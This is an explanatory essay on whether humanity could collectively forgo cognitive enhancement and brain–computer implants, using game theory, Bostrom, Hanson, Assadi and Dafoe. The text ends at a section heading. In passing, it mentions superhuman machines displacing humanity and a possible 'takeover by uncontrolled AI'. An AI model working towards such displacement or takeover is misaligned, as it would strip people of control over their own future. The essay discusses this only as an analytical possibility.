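# Whether Humanity Could Collectively Forgo Cognitive Enhancement and Brain–Machine Integration

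## What would be forgone, and what forgoing it would mean

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental abilities, such as memory or attention, through drugs, stimulation, genetic selection or editing, or devices. Brain–machine integration means linking a brain to a computer so closely that the two work as one system. The linking device is called a brain–computer interface, or BCI. For more than thirty years, writers have disagreed over whether humanity as a whole could decide to forgo both. Some think competition between people, companies and states makes this impossible. Others think societies have turned down useful technologies before and could turn down these.

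The philosophers Bostrom and Roache (2009) count education, meditation, coffee and e-mail as enhancements in *Smart Policy*, because they all extend what a mind can do. Nobody proposes to give up schools, so the dispute is about a narrower meaning of the word. The usual meaning, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), is biomedical interventions that improve people beyond what it takes to restore or sustain health.

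### The routes, from the pharmacy to the thought experiment

Stimulants are already widely used. Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during the day and makes people drowsy. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, raises the levels of two chemical messengers involved in attention, and modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, keeps people awake. Bostrom and Roache pointed out in 2009 that every licensed drug with some enhancing effect had started out as a treatment for a disease, because the licensing system made no provision for medicines that only enhance healthy people.

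Brain stimulation is a little further off as a tool for healthy people. A device on the scalp passes a weak current through the skull, or a magnetic coil induces one, making the neurons underneath more or less likely to fire. Surgeons can also place electrodes deep inside the brain. GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement*, a forecast from a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, rates stimulation as much more mature than its neighbouring fields, though doctors use it mainly to treat patients.

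Embryo selection takes place before a child exists. A couple makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small statistical effects of many variants into a score, and the clinic implants the embryo with the preferred score. The procedure does not change any DNA. The parents choose among genetic combinations they could have produced anyway, which limits how large an effect selection can have.

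Heritable genome editing does not have that limit. An enzyme cuts the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm at a chosen place, and the sequence changes as the cell repairs the cut. The resulting child can pass the change on. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called genetic engineering the most powerful of these technologies and very nearly the most dangerous because, he argued, equal rights rest on people being much alike to begin with.

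Brain implants record electrical activity from inside the skull, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movement or word. Some devices also send signals to the brain. The best-known company, Elon Musk's Neuralink, had 21 people in trials by January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (2026). GESDA thinks implants with millions of electrodes could enhance cognition, and expects them in about 25 years.

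Uploading is the hypothetical copying of a mind into software. A scanner would record a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy. This assumes that a mind does not depend on the material it runs on. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reported general agreement on that point at a 1992 workshop, but conceded that the workshop's title, "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", had drawn a sympathetic crowd. In practice, uploading would also need at least a neuron-by-neuron model of the individual brain. GESDA says that a complete fusion of brain and computer would need such a model too, and judges the model out of reach for the foreseeable future.

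### One implant, treatment and enhancement

Casey Harrell, 47, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023 a surgeon placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that coordinates speech. As NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) explains, the electrodes pick up signals when Harrell tries to talk, and software turns them into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice built from old recordings of him speaks them aloud. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute, with over 99% of words correct in controlled tests. The system was less accurate in everyday use. According to NIH, he rated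 79% of sentences correct or mostly correct and repaired another 13%, which presumably make up the 92% that UC Davis Health gives. He is the study's only participant, as Nature Asia notes, and his carers needed training.

Conversational English runs at roughly 150 words a minute, so Harrell is still well short of the speech he lost to the disease, and nobody would call this enhancement. Musk's goal for Neuralink's own implant, quoted in Fortune (2024), is for a paralysed user to communicate "faster than a speed typist or auctioneer". If decoding improves that much, a healthy person might want it too. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, explain that the attraction is speed, since brain signals can reach a computer much faster when they do not have to pass through fingers on a keyboard, but they see no compelling use for healthy people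 at present. Neuralink nonetheless hopes to put its device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025), and IBTimes UK reported in May 2026 that the plan stood.

Somewhere between Harrell and that customer, treatment becomes enhancement, but it is hard to say where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of drawing the line. One leaves it to the medical profession, so that treatment is whatever professional standards endorse. But doctors have a long record of taking new problems into medicine, and the line would move whenever neurosurgeons changed their standards.

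Another test, normal functioning, counts an intervention as treatment if it brings people back to the range typical of the species, and as enhancement if it takes them above that range. On this test, Harrell's implant would become an enhancement if a software update let him talk faster than the fastest natural talkers, even though the electrodes were unchanged. The test also wrongly classes vaccines as enhancements, since they can raise resistance above the normal level. Critics also ask whether a powered wheelchair should slow down at the distance where a walker would tire.

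The remaining test is whether a person has a diagnosis. Harrell passes however fast he speaks, even at an auctioneer's pace, and his healthy neighbour never does. This is the clearest of the three tests, but it works only as long as the boundaries of diagnoses stay fixed, and writers on opposite sides of the wider debate agree that they don't. Fukuyama, who wants to defend the line between disorder and health, complains that attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) shades into ordinary restlessness, and that busy parents and schools use Ritalin in unclear cases. Bostrom and Roache, who want medicine to stop depending on that line, complain that people who would benefit from a drug for concentration must first be classed as having a disease to get it.

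The distinction between therapy and enhancement survives all this. Restoring a man's speech and speeding up a healthy typist are different acts even when the hardware is identical. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* adds that the blurred line is a problem only for people who want to base a rule on it, which anyone who proposes to forgo enhancement must do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are no enhancement technologies as such, only enhancing uses, and most of the tools will arrive as therapies and then spread "off-label", meaning for purposes that no regulator approved. An agreement to abstain would therefore have to govern what people do with devices that hospitals already own. The alternative is to give up the devices altogether, including the one that lets Harrell speak, which almost nobody on either side of the debate is willing to do.

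### Delay, partial ban, abstention

To forgo a technology is to abstain from it worldwide, for decades or permanently, even though someone could build it. Most actual proposals ask for much less. Bublitz and colleagues want a moratorium on selling non-medical brain implants until researchers have devised a proper test of their effects on the mind and settled the main ethical questions. They also want to ban such implants for children, but an adult in a country with a working test could still buy one.

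A delay can affect whether abstention happens, but it is not itself abstention. Bublitz and colleagues argue that restrictions face immense hurdles once a product has reached the mass market, citing the smartphone as an example. If they are right, a stricter rule would be easiest to adopt before the first sale. But abstention would also have to survive changes of government and falling prices, and hold in every country with a competent clinic.

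How much cheating a collective agreement to forgo enhancement could withstand depends on the type of enhancement. A few students taking modafinil before an exam change very little, but one child with an edited genome can pass the edit to descendants who never broke any rule. Mind uploading is not yet possible, so people can currently give up only the research.

### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call enhancement inevitable may mean that the technology will become possible, that someone will use it, or that everyone will have to follow. Vinge moves from the first claim to the second when he writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". The Singularity is his name for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence takes over the work of making progress. His reason is that a ban only lets somebody else get there first. Fukuyama thinks it neither possible nor desirable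 to stop the growth of knowledge, but says that "we can steer technology", meaning the products that people make from that knowledge. When an interviewer in Christianity Today's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) suggested that he did not regard a posthuman future as inevitable, he agreed, saying "We have a choice".

Harrell's implant is good evidence that electrodes can carry language out of a brain, but almost no evidence about whether a healthy office worker would agree to brain surgery. If Neuralink finds its volunteer in 2030, we will know that someone will use an implant, but not whether the volunteer's colleagues must get one to keep their jobs. Similarly, proof that athletes dope because their rivals do would not bring a drug that doubles memory any closer to existing. Only negative findings carry over from one claim to the next, because if a technique doesn't work, nobody can use it to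 any effect and nobody will have to adopt it to keep up.

The claim that everyone will have to follow usually rests on a collective action problem, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off when all do it. In a crowded restaurant, for example, people at one table raise their voices to be heard over the room, so people at the next table have to speak up too. Eventually everybody is shouting and nobody hears any better than before. No single table can fix this by talking quietly, because the people at it would no longer hear each other.

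Doping in sport has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how one athlete's illicit advantage pressures others to cheat. Bublitz and colleagues expect similar pressure among employees if implants make some of them more competitive, and fear that people would then accept damage to their health to keep up.

The comparison holds only to the extent that the benefit comes from being ahead of other people. Thinking more clearly might still be very useful if everyone did it, whereas shouting in a restaurant would not. Bostrom and Roache cite economic models of lead in drinking water, in which a loss of even a few points of intelligence does significant economic harm, and infer that a gain of the same size could do comparable good. If they are right, universal enhancement would resemble universal literacy more than shouting in a restaurant. People who cannot read are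 under heavy pressure to learn, but few regard this as a trap. So even someone who is sure that everyone will have to adopt enhancement still has to show that this will leave people worse off.

### The camps

Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec are the best-known writers who predict greater-than-human intelligence. Neither welcomed it in every respect. Vinge wrote that the time afterwards could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities, while Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described humanity's displacement by its "artificial progeny" with something close to parental pride.

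Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben hold that people can and should refuse. Fukuyama would regulate biotechnology to steer it towards therapy and away from redesign. In *Enough*, McKibben argues that people must learn to say "enough" to robotics and nanotechnology as well as genetic engineering. He bases part of his case on past societies that turned down tools within their reach.

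Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu take the other side of the moral question. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) calls his own side transhumanists, who want enhancements made widely available and the choice left to individuals and parents. It calls the other side bioconservatives, and lists both Fukuyama and McKibben among them. Savulescu's *New breeds of humans* (2005) goes beyond permitting enhancement, arguing that anyone who accepts a duty to treat and prevent disease is already committed to enhancement insofar as it promotes well-being, since well-being is the purpose of treatment.

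Vinge and Moravec predict what will happen, Bostrom and Savulescu recommend what should happen, and Fukuyama and McKibben do both. These are separate questions, so a reader can consistently think that enhancement is coming and will be a disaster, or that humanity could easily refuse it but would be foolish to do so.

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Human enhancement and machine intelligence are different technologies, and a newcomer may wonder why people argue over them together. Much of the answer is in Vinge's 1993 essay, which lists four ways in which intelligence greater than human might arise:

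- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The last two would amplify human intelligence. Vinge thought this was very likely much easier than building a mind from nothing, because in people the hardest development problems "have already been solved". He had hoped it would also be safer but became unsure, because a few amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite" with all the competitive instincts that evolution gave them. His guess that it would be easier has not held up well so far. Bostrom and Roache observed in 2009 that the most dramatic gains in effective mental performance had come from computing and information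 technology, not medicine, and no drug or implant has changed that since.

If Vinge's list is right, banning one route to superhuman intelligence leaves the others open. A society that gave up implants and gene editing could still build superhuman machines, and would then face them with unenhanced minds. If it gave up the machines instead, enhancement could still make some of its citizens superhumanly intelligent. Each camp can therefore cite the other technology as a reason either to enhance people so that they keep pace or to stop both.

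Moravec's version of the machine route adds the idea of machine culture, meaning knowledge, conventions and practices that machines produce and pass on. Libraries and computers have long stored human culture, but people still write most of it and decide what to keep. Moravec expected machines to take over that work, until culture passed "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery". A machine culture need not be beyond human understanding. A shorthand that one program develops and other programs learn from it is already a small machine culture, and an engineer might decode it quickly. Machine culture becomes superhuman when people can no longer follow or match it. Moravec concluded that the human race would be "swept away", but this does not follow from superhuman machine culture alone, since people can still be able to switch off something they no longer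 understand.

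## Theoretical arguments that competition rules out abstaining

Vinge argues that banning work towards superhuman intelligence would let somebody else develop it first. He thinks progress would continue even if every government in the world lived in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation offers an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Engineers could build safety rules into a superhuman machine, but Vinge thinks that rules strict enough to work would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would then favour the more dangerous design.

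He was writing about automation and did not explain how the competition works. Modeling the competition as a simple game makes it easier to see what his conclusion depends on.

### Two rival states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to enhance their citizens without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each pair.

| | B abstains | B enhances |
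|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A enhances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both states abstain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both enhance, each gets only 2, since both have paid for the technology and run its risks without gaining an advantage. If only one enhances, it gains an advantage and gets 4, while its rival gets 1.

If B abstains, A gets 4 by enhancing and 3 by abstaining. If B enhances, A gets 2 by enhancing and 1 by abstaining. Enhancing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both enhance and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by abstaining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to abstain would not help, because each state gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

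The table's payoffs reflect one side of the moral debate, because they make mutual enhancement worse than mutual abstention, as Fukuyama and McKibben would agree. Bostrom and Roache expect smarter populations to be better off all round, so they might put 5, 5 in the bottom right cell. Mutual enhancement would then no longer leave both states worse off than mutual abstention.

The game changes if the lone enhancer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs keep their original values. This might happen because other countries impose sanctions or because the implant works less well than its makers hoped. If B abstains, A now gets 3 by abstaining and 2.5 by enhancing, so A should abstain. If B enhances, A should still enhance, since 2 is better than 1. Each state's best move is to do whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to switch once both abstain or both enhance. This is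 an assurance game, and its outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to abstain.

Whether A does better by abstaining depends on p, the probability A assigns to B abstaining. Abstaining gives A an average payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, while enhancing gives 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p, so abstaining is better if p is above two thirds. If tougher sanctions cut the lone enhancer's payoff from 2.5 to 1.5, A needs to be only 40% confident that B will abstain. A credible penalty can therefore sustain an agreement even if nobody ever has to impose it.

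So Vinge is right if a country gains more by enhancing alone than by mutual restraint, and otherwise he is wrong, or at least not clearly right. Which option gains it more will vary with the technology. A country that starts editing embryos has to wait about twenty years for its first edited adults, while one that gives its programmers a better stimulant could benefit the same week.

The game that states face will also change over time. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete. The same implant could put two states in a prisoner's dilemma during a cold war and in an assurance game after it. An agreement meant to last for decades has to hold through periods of intense competition.

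### Twenty states, five decades

Many more than two states could develop most of these technologies. Suppose there are 20, and each has a 98% chance of abstaining through any given decade. The probability that a single state abstains for five decades is 0.98^5, or about 90%. But 20 states over five decades make 100 chances to fail, so the probability that they all abstain is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If each state's chance per decade were 99.9%, that probability would be 0.999^100, or about 90%.

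The prospects for worldwide restraint thus depend on whether a government's chance of defecting in a decade is closer to 2% or to 0.1%, and nobody can estimate a political probability that finely. The calculation is still a useful warning against concluding from one country's restraint, or from one decade without defections, that the whole world could keep it up.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that each government decides independently, which is doubtful. The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *The World Forager Elite*, asks why supposedly competing countries so often make the same regulatory choices. If one nation gives up a technology, the others should be more eager to try it. Yet most of the world, he says, copied American rules on aircraft and the radio spectrum, including rules he considers plainly bad. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human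 cloning, but it did not.

Hanson's explanation is that elites around the world talk to each other, form a consensus and press the authorities in each country to follow it. Regulators mostly comply because they get far more blame for a failure when they have done something unusual. He compares this to forager bands, which gossiped about a problem until they agreed, after which anyone who disobeyed lost status. He adds a point from John Nye that would strengthen the effect. Only a few nations can pursue a new technology in its early years, so they set the first standards, and cautious regulators elsewhere later hesitate to defy those standards.

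If Hanson is right, long-term abstention is much more likely. If all 20 states act as one bloc with a 98% chance of abstaining in each decade, there are five chances to fail instead of 100, and the probability of lasting five decades rises from 13% to 90%. With four independent blocs, it is about 67%. Each state's chance of abstaining in a given decade is still 98%, so the increase comes entirely from states deciding together.

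Human cloning is a weak test of this, though, because a country that gives up cloning people loses very little. It would be more impressive if elites had held back a technology that made armies or economies stronger. Hanson's other main example is the response to the coronavirus in early 2020, when most of the world switched to lockdowns within weeks. Even then Sweden did without a general lockdown, and one exception is all it takes to break a worldwide ban. Hanson also notes that policy varies much more over time than between countries. Restraint that depends on a shared consensus might hold everywhere for thirty years and then collapse everywhere in one. (He would not necessarily mind. He thinks the world tries out far too few policies, and he wrote the essay as a complaint.)

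The figure of 13% also counts a single defection as total failure. That fits the strict meaning of "forgo", but one defection does not necessarily force others to follow. If an agreement could survive with one or two of the 20 states outside it, and states that left never came back, its chance of surviving five decades would be about 70% on the original assumptions.

The number of defectors that other countries could tolerate depends on what the defectors do. A small country that sells embryo selection to medical tourists puts little pressure on its neighbours for a generation. A country that ran a mind as software and let it copy itself would put pressure on them much sooner, and Bostrom worries about this kind of case.

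### Bostrom's evolutionary argument

The players in the games above stay the same throughout, but Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers a longer process in which competition changes who the players are. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will reliably keep improving things because it has already taken life from simple replicators to minds and language. His first answer is that our ancestors may have been lucky. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and they would look back on an unbroken record of success. He puts more weight on a second answer, that even a reliable trend can end, and illustrates it with two futures in which life keeps becoming more complex and intelligent while everything people value disappears.

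In "The Mindless Outsourcers", people learn to upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then work out how to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and how to connect modules from different people. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that needs its accounts done can rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing any arithmetic. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to make its decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that rent.

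This process may leave no complete minds, only modules and vast assemblies of modules. Bostrom fears that none of these structures would be conscious, though he has no objection to minds made of silicon. The economy could be enormously rich and contain nobody to enjoy it. He admits that this might not happen, because the most efficient arrangement could be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that once modules can be copied at will.

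In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, a milder one, the workers stay conscious, but competition removes what makes their lives worth living, such as humour, love, games, art and friendship. The most competitive activity might be non-stop drudgery that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom calls the beings who lose in both scenarios "eudaemonic" agents, after the Greek word for flourishing. They are conscious and keep interests that give them no competitive advantage.

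Bostrom argues that music and jokes need not be useful today just because evolution produced them, since human beings are poorly adapted to their present environment. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Natural selection would eventually correct this, but slowly, because a human child takes about fifteen years to mature. Uploads would not have this delay, because a copy is an adult at once. Their population could double within days, much faster than any economy can grow. Average income would then fall to subsistence, and an upload that spent its time on poetry could not pay its own running costs.

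Bostrom also considers a more hopeful idea, that art and play might survive as ways of advertising fitness. Animals and people often do useless things to show off, as a peacock does with his tail, because only the fit can spare the resources. He has several doubts about this idea. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor could inspect an upload and certify its abilities using fewer resources than a performance would take. And plenty of extravagant display has no value in itself, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

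Eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted in two ways. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards nothing. For example, if two societies start with equal wealth and one grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 3%, the slower one will own about 27% of the total after a century, although it will be seven times richer than when it started. After five centuries it will own less than 1%. Bostrom regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the eudaemonic agents could have put the lost space and matter to better use.

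Someone who cares mainly about whether people can go on living decent human lives, and not about how much of the universe they own, could dispute that judgement and find the shrinking share acceptable. For that person, Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that the larger party would eventually take the smaller one's property. Bostrom questions whether the eudaemonic agents could prevent this in the long run, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they couldn't.

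### Prevention, taxes and the singleton

Bostrom sees two possible remedies. One is to stop non-eudaemonic variants from arising, which he calls a non-starter. This is the closest he comes to discussing abstention. Advanced societies could prevent copying errors by checking each copy against its original. But new kinds of agent would also arise when people combined modules, enhanced their abilities, learned things or picked up new ideas, and nobody could foresee all the results. Stopping this might require a completely static society that banned enhancement and individual experiment. Bostrom calls such a world "fossilized" and intrinsically undesirable.

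He adds that prevention would come too late anyway. Some people alive today would happily upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

Neither objection is decisive against forgoing enhancement. Calling the static society undesirable is a value judgement, and a bioconservative could reply that a ban on uploading would still leave room for new music, new ideas and new governments. People who would copy themselves are a threat only if uploading is available, since without it they would multiply no faster than anyone else who wants a large family. Bostrom's case against prevention is therefore much stronger once the technology is in use than before it exists.

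Bostrom would prefer to modify the "fitness function", the conditions that determine which types multiply. A ban on outsourcing would be a crude and very costly way to do this, because outsourcing is assumed to be the most efficient way to do many jobs. Taxing it and subsidizing eudaemonic minds would cost less. Suppose that an assembly of modules earns 100 and a eudaemonic mind earns 80. A tax of 15 on the assembly, paid to the eudaemonic mind, leaves them with 85 and 95, so the eudaemonic type can now spread faster. Outsourcing would continue wherever its advantage was large enough to cover the tax. Bostrom wants to keep the other types from taking over the eudaemonic niche, but not to eliminate them, since they could be very useful.

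Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value eudaemonic lives could fund them themselves. First, powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob eudaemonic ones, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Second, eudaemonic agents might change their values over time or have descendants who do not share them. Third, the survival of the eudaemonic type is a public good. A million people may all want it to survive, but each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

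Bostrom argues that a single country could tax outsourcing within its borders, but the tax would lower its output, and rival countries without the tax would grow faster. Selection would then work on countries instead of individuals. In the long run, the taxing countries would have to drop the policy or become marginal, and they might drop it much sooner if they foresaw this. Only a singleton could avoid this pressure, because it has no outside competitors.

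In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires that a singleton be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine. Even a moral code might qualify if it required its followers to favour one another over everyone else. Once enough people had adopted such a code and could check on each other, outsiders would benefit from joining. In the two-state game, a code like this would lower the payoff of enhancing alone.

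Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that the claim that only a singleton could steer evolution becomes less surprising. He says the one essential property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, so saying that such a problem needs a singleton is close to saying that it needs a solution. The claim is stronger if it means that a treaty on one technology could never last unless the parties also controlled everything else that might upset the balance between them. Bostrom does not argue for this stronger claim in detail, and someone who wants only a durable ban on, say, heritable genome editing has reason to challenge it.

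Bostrom cautions that nobody knows whether the dystopian course is the default. Even if it is, and only a singleton could prevent it, he regards what to promote now as a separate question, because a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. If a single state goes bad today, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, and better-run countries provide a model for reformers. None of these protections would work under a bad singleton, which might last for ever if it had good surveillance and some form of mind control. Bostrom nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind will eventually form, since human societies have grown from bands to city-states to nations and international organisations.

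### Assadi's three escapes

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* finds three ways out, where Bostrom offers only one. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he thinks this has happened before, with the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people per unit of land than foraging does, so farmers tended to win fights over territory with foragers, who had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably have refused the change if anyone had been able to ask them.

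The modern world looks less harsh. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi thinks this harms their economies. He suspects that countries may be free to make such choices only temporarily. People have wealth to spare because economies have lately grown faster than populations, which cannot continue forever. Technology has also changed so fast that competition has not had time to weed out customs that do badly at any particular level of it, but it would have time if progress slowed down.

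The most obvious escape from competition is a world government, which could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but have bad results in the long run. States might gradually hand over power to one, or a single country might conquer the rest. Assadi thinks uneven growth could lead to such a conquest, and notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would also have to last. Even a million years would be a tiny part of the time for which the Earth will support life, though a ban on implants for the next fifty years would only need a government that lasted that long.

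Strong multilateral coordination is the escape closest to what people usually mean by humanity forgoing a technology. Here Assadi draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people often solve collective action problems without a government or private property. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were at risk of overfishing their waters, so they agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting spots, and each boat moved on by one spot every day so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers watched for cheats and enforced the rules themselves.

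Their success shows that people can escape the prisoner's dilemma when they play it repeatedly. Suppose that each day in Alanya has the payoffs of the original two-state game, and that cooperation ends for good after anyone cheats. A fisher who cheats gets 4 today and 2 on every later day, while an honest fisher gets 3 every day, so the cheat gains 1 today and loses 1 on every later day. Cheating is worthwhile only for someone who cares less than half as much about each day as about the day before, and few people are that impatient.

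States deciding about enhancement are in a worse position than the fishers. A fisher who takes the wrong spot finds another boat there, but enhancement in a fertility clinic could go unnoticed. The fishers could also respond the next morning, whereas rival governments might need years, and many ministers care less than half as much about the next decade as about this one. Most seriously, the threat to stop cooperating deters a state only if it still needs the others' cooperation. A country that gained a permanent lead from enhancement might never face that punishment.

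Assadi describes the same difficulty as a commitment problem. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could avoid it by dividing what is in dispute 60 to 40. But the weaker country has no guarantee that the stronger one, made even stronger by the deal, will not come back for the rest. Assadi mentions a proposal to require countries that sign a treaty to deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. He also thinks that reliable lie detection might help leaders prove their intentions, and Bostrom thinks the same of mind-scanning. Technologies for reading brains might then be among the best ways to enforce a ban, which is a little awkward for its supporters.

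A strong defensive advantage would let people live as they like without an agreement, because they could safely ignore their competitors. Farmers displaced foragers across the continents, but they could not reach the foragers of the Andaman Islands until ships improved. In the two-state game, a lone enhancer might still get 4, while the abstainer gets 2.5 instead of 1 because its defences hold. If B enhances, A now does better by abstaining, since 2.5 is more than the 2 it would get by enhancing too. If B abstains, A is still tempted to enhance. So one of the two will probably enhance, and the other will not have to follow. Humanity as a whole would not have forgone enhancement, but a country that wanted to remain unenhanced could do so.

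If an evolutionary future is certain in the absence of all three conditions, its probability must be at least as high as the probability that all three are absent. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers for the three terms and recommends no overall estimate. He argues only that to dismiss the possibility of an unchosen future, one must be very confident about at least one of the escapes. For example, someone who put the terms at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would get 0.336, so at least a one in three chance of such a future. To bring that below 5% while keeping the first two figures, they would have to be more than 91% sure of a strong defensive advantage. Assadi also notes that the result must be lowered if extinction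 or a takeover by uncontrolled AI might happen first. A 20% chance of that would reduce 0.336 to about 0.27.

Assadi's escapes are ways for humanity to get what it chooses, and it could choose implants for everyone. A world government might make enhancement compulsory, or a group of allied states might agree to subsidise it. The remaining 66% is therefore not the chance that humanity forgoes enhancement.

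The bound also depends on the assumption that competition always rules out abstaining when none of the escapes is available. This is a strong assumption, because competition can push the world only towards technologies that give somebody an advantage, and some may not give enough of one to matter.

### When competition dictates technology

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to work out when it does matter in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Most historians and sociologists of technology had come to reject this view. When they studied how inventions such as the bicycle developed, they found that people with competing ideas and interests had made choices, and that the results could have been different.

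Dafoe thinks these scholars were right about the details but wrong to conclude that there was no larger pattern. Someone who studies one factory for ten years will see a lot of choice, while someone who studies all societies over a thousand years will see them move in much the same direction, towards more energy, faster transport and stronger materials, whether or not the people involved wanted to. He attributes this to competition. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology for a while, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

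The inevitability claim therefore depends on three conditions. The technology must provide a real advantage over rivals, the rivals must be competing hard enough to exploit it, and there must be enough time for competition to eliminate the less competitive. Farming met all three over several thousand years, but a drug that helps a tired student through one night does not obviously meet any of them. Assadi, citing Dafoe's paper, accepts that choice and imitation shaped the recent past more than the elimination of the less competitive did. Even if Dafoe is right about change over millennia, there may be considerable room for refusal over decades.

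Critics worry that talk of inevitability reduces that room. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticizes politicians and computer scientists for presenting AI as an outside force to which people can only adapt, although most scholars of technology believe that societies shape the technologies they use. The essay opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that belief in technology as an outside force has real consequences even if it is false. One of its examples is the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful new kind of bomb was possible and hinting at German interest in uranium. The United States then built the bomb to beat Germany to it, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

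In an assurance game, that kind of mistake is enough to start a race. When the payoff for enhancing alone is 2.5, each state abstains as long as it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. If each keeps hearing that the other is bound to enhance, their confidence drops below that level and both enhance, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe responds to the critics that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of what they can change, or they will waste their effort where the system will cancel it out. That is the right advice for a prisoner's dilemma. If enhancing alone has a payoff of 4, a government will do it however much it trusts its rival, and a campaign to convince people that enhancement is not inevitable will achieve nothing unless it also lowers that payoff.

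## Trials and measurements of how much enhancement gives

Whether rival states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how much one of them gains by enhancing alone. Nobody has measured this gain for a state, but researchers have measured the effects of several kinds of enhancement on individuals, and a state cannot be strongly tempted by an enhancement that barely helps its users.

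Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an effect of 0.2 is roughly comparable to three IQ points.

### Study drugs and brain stimulation

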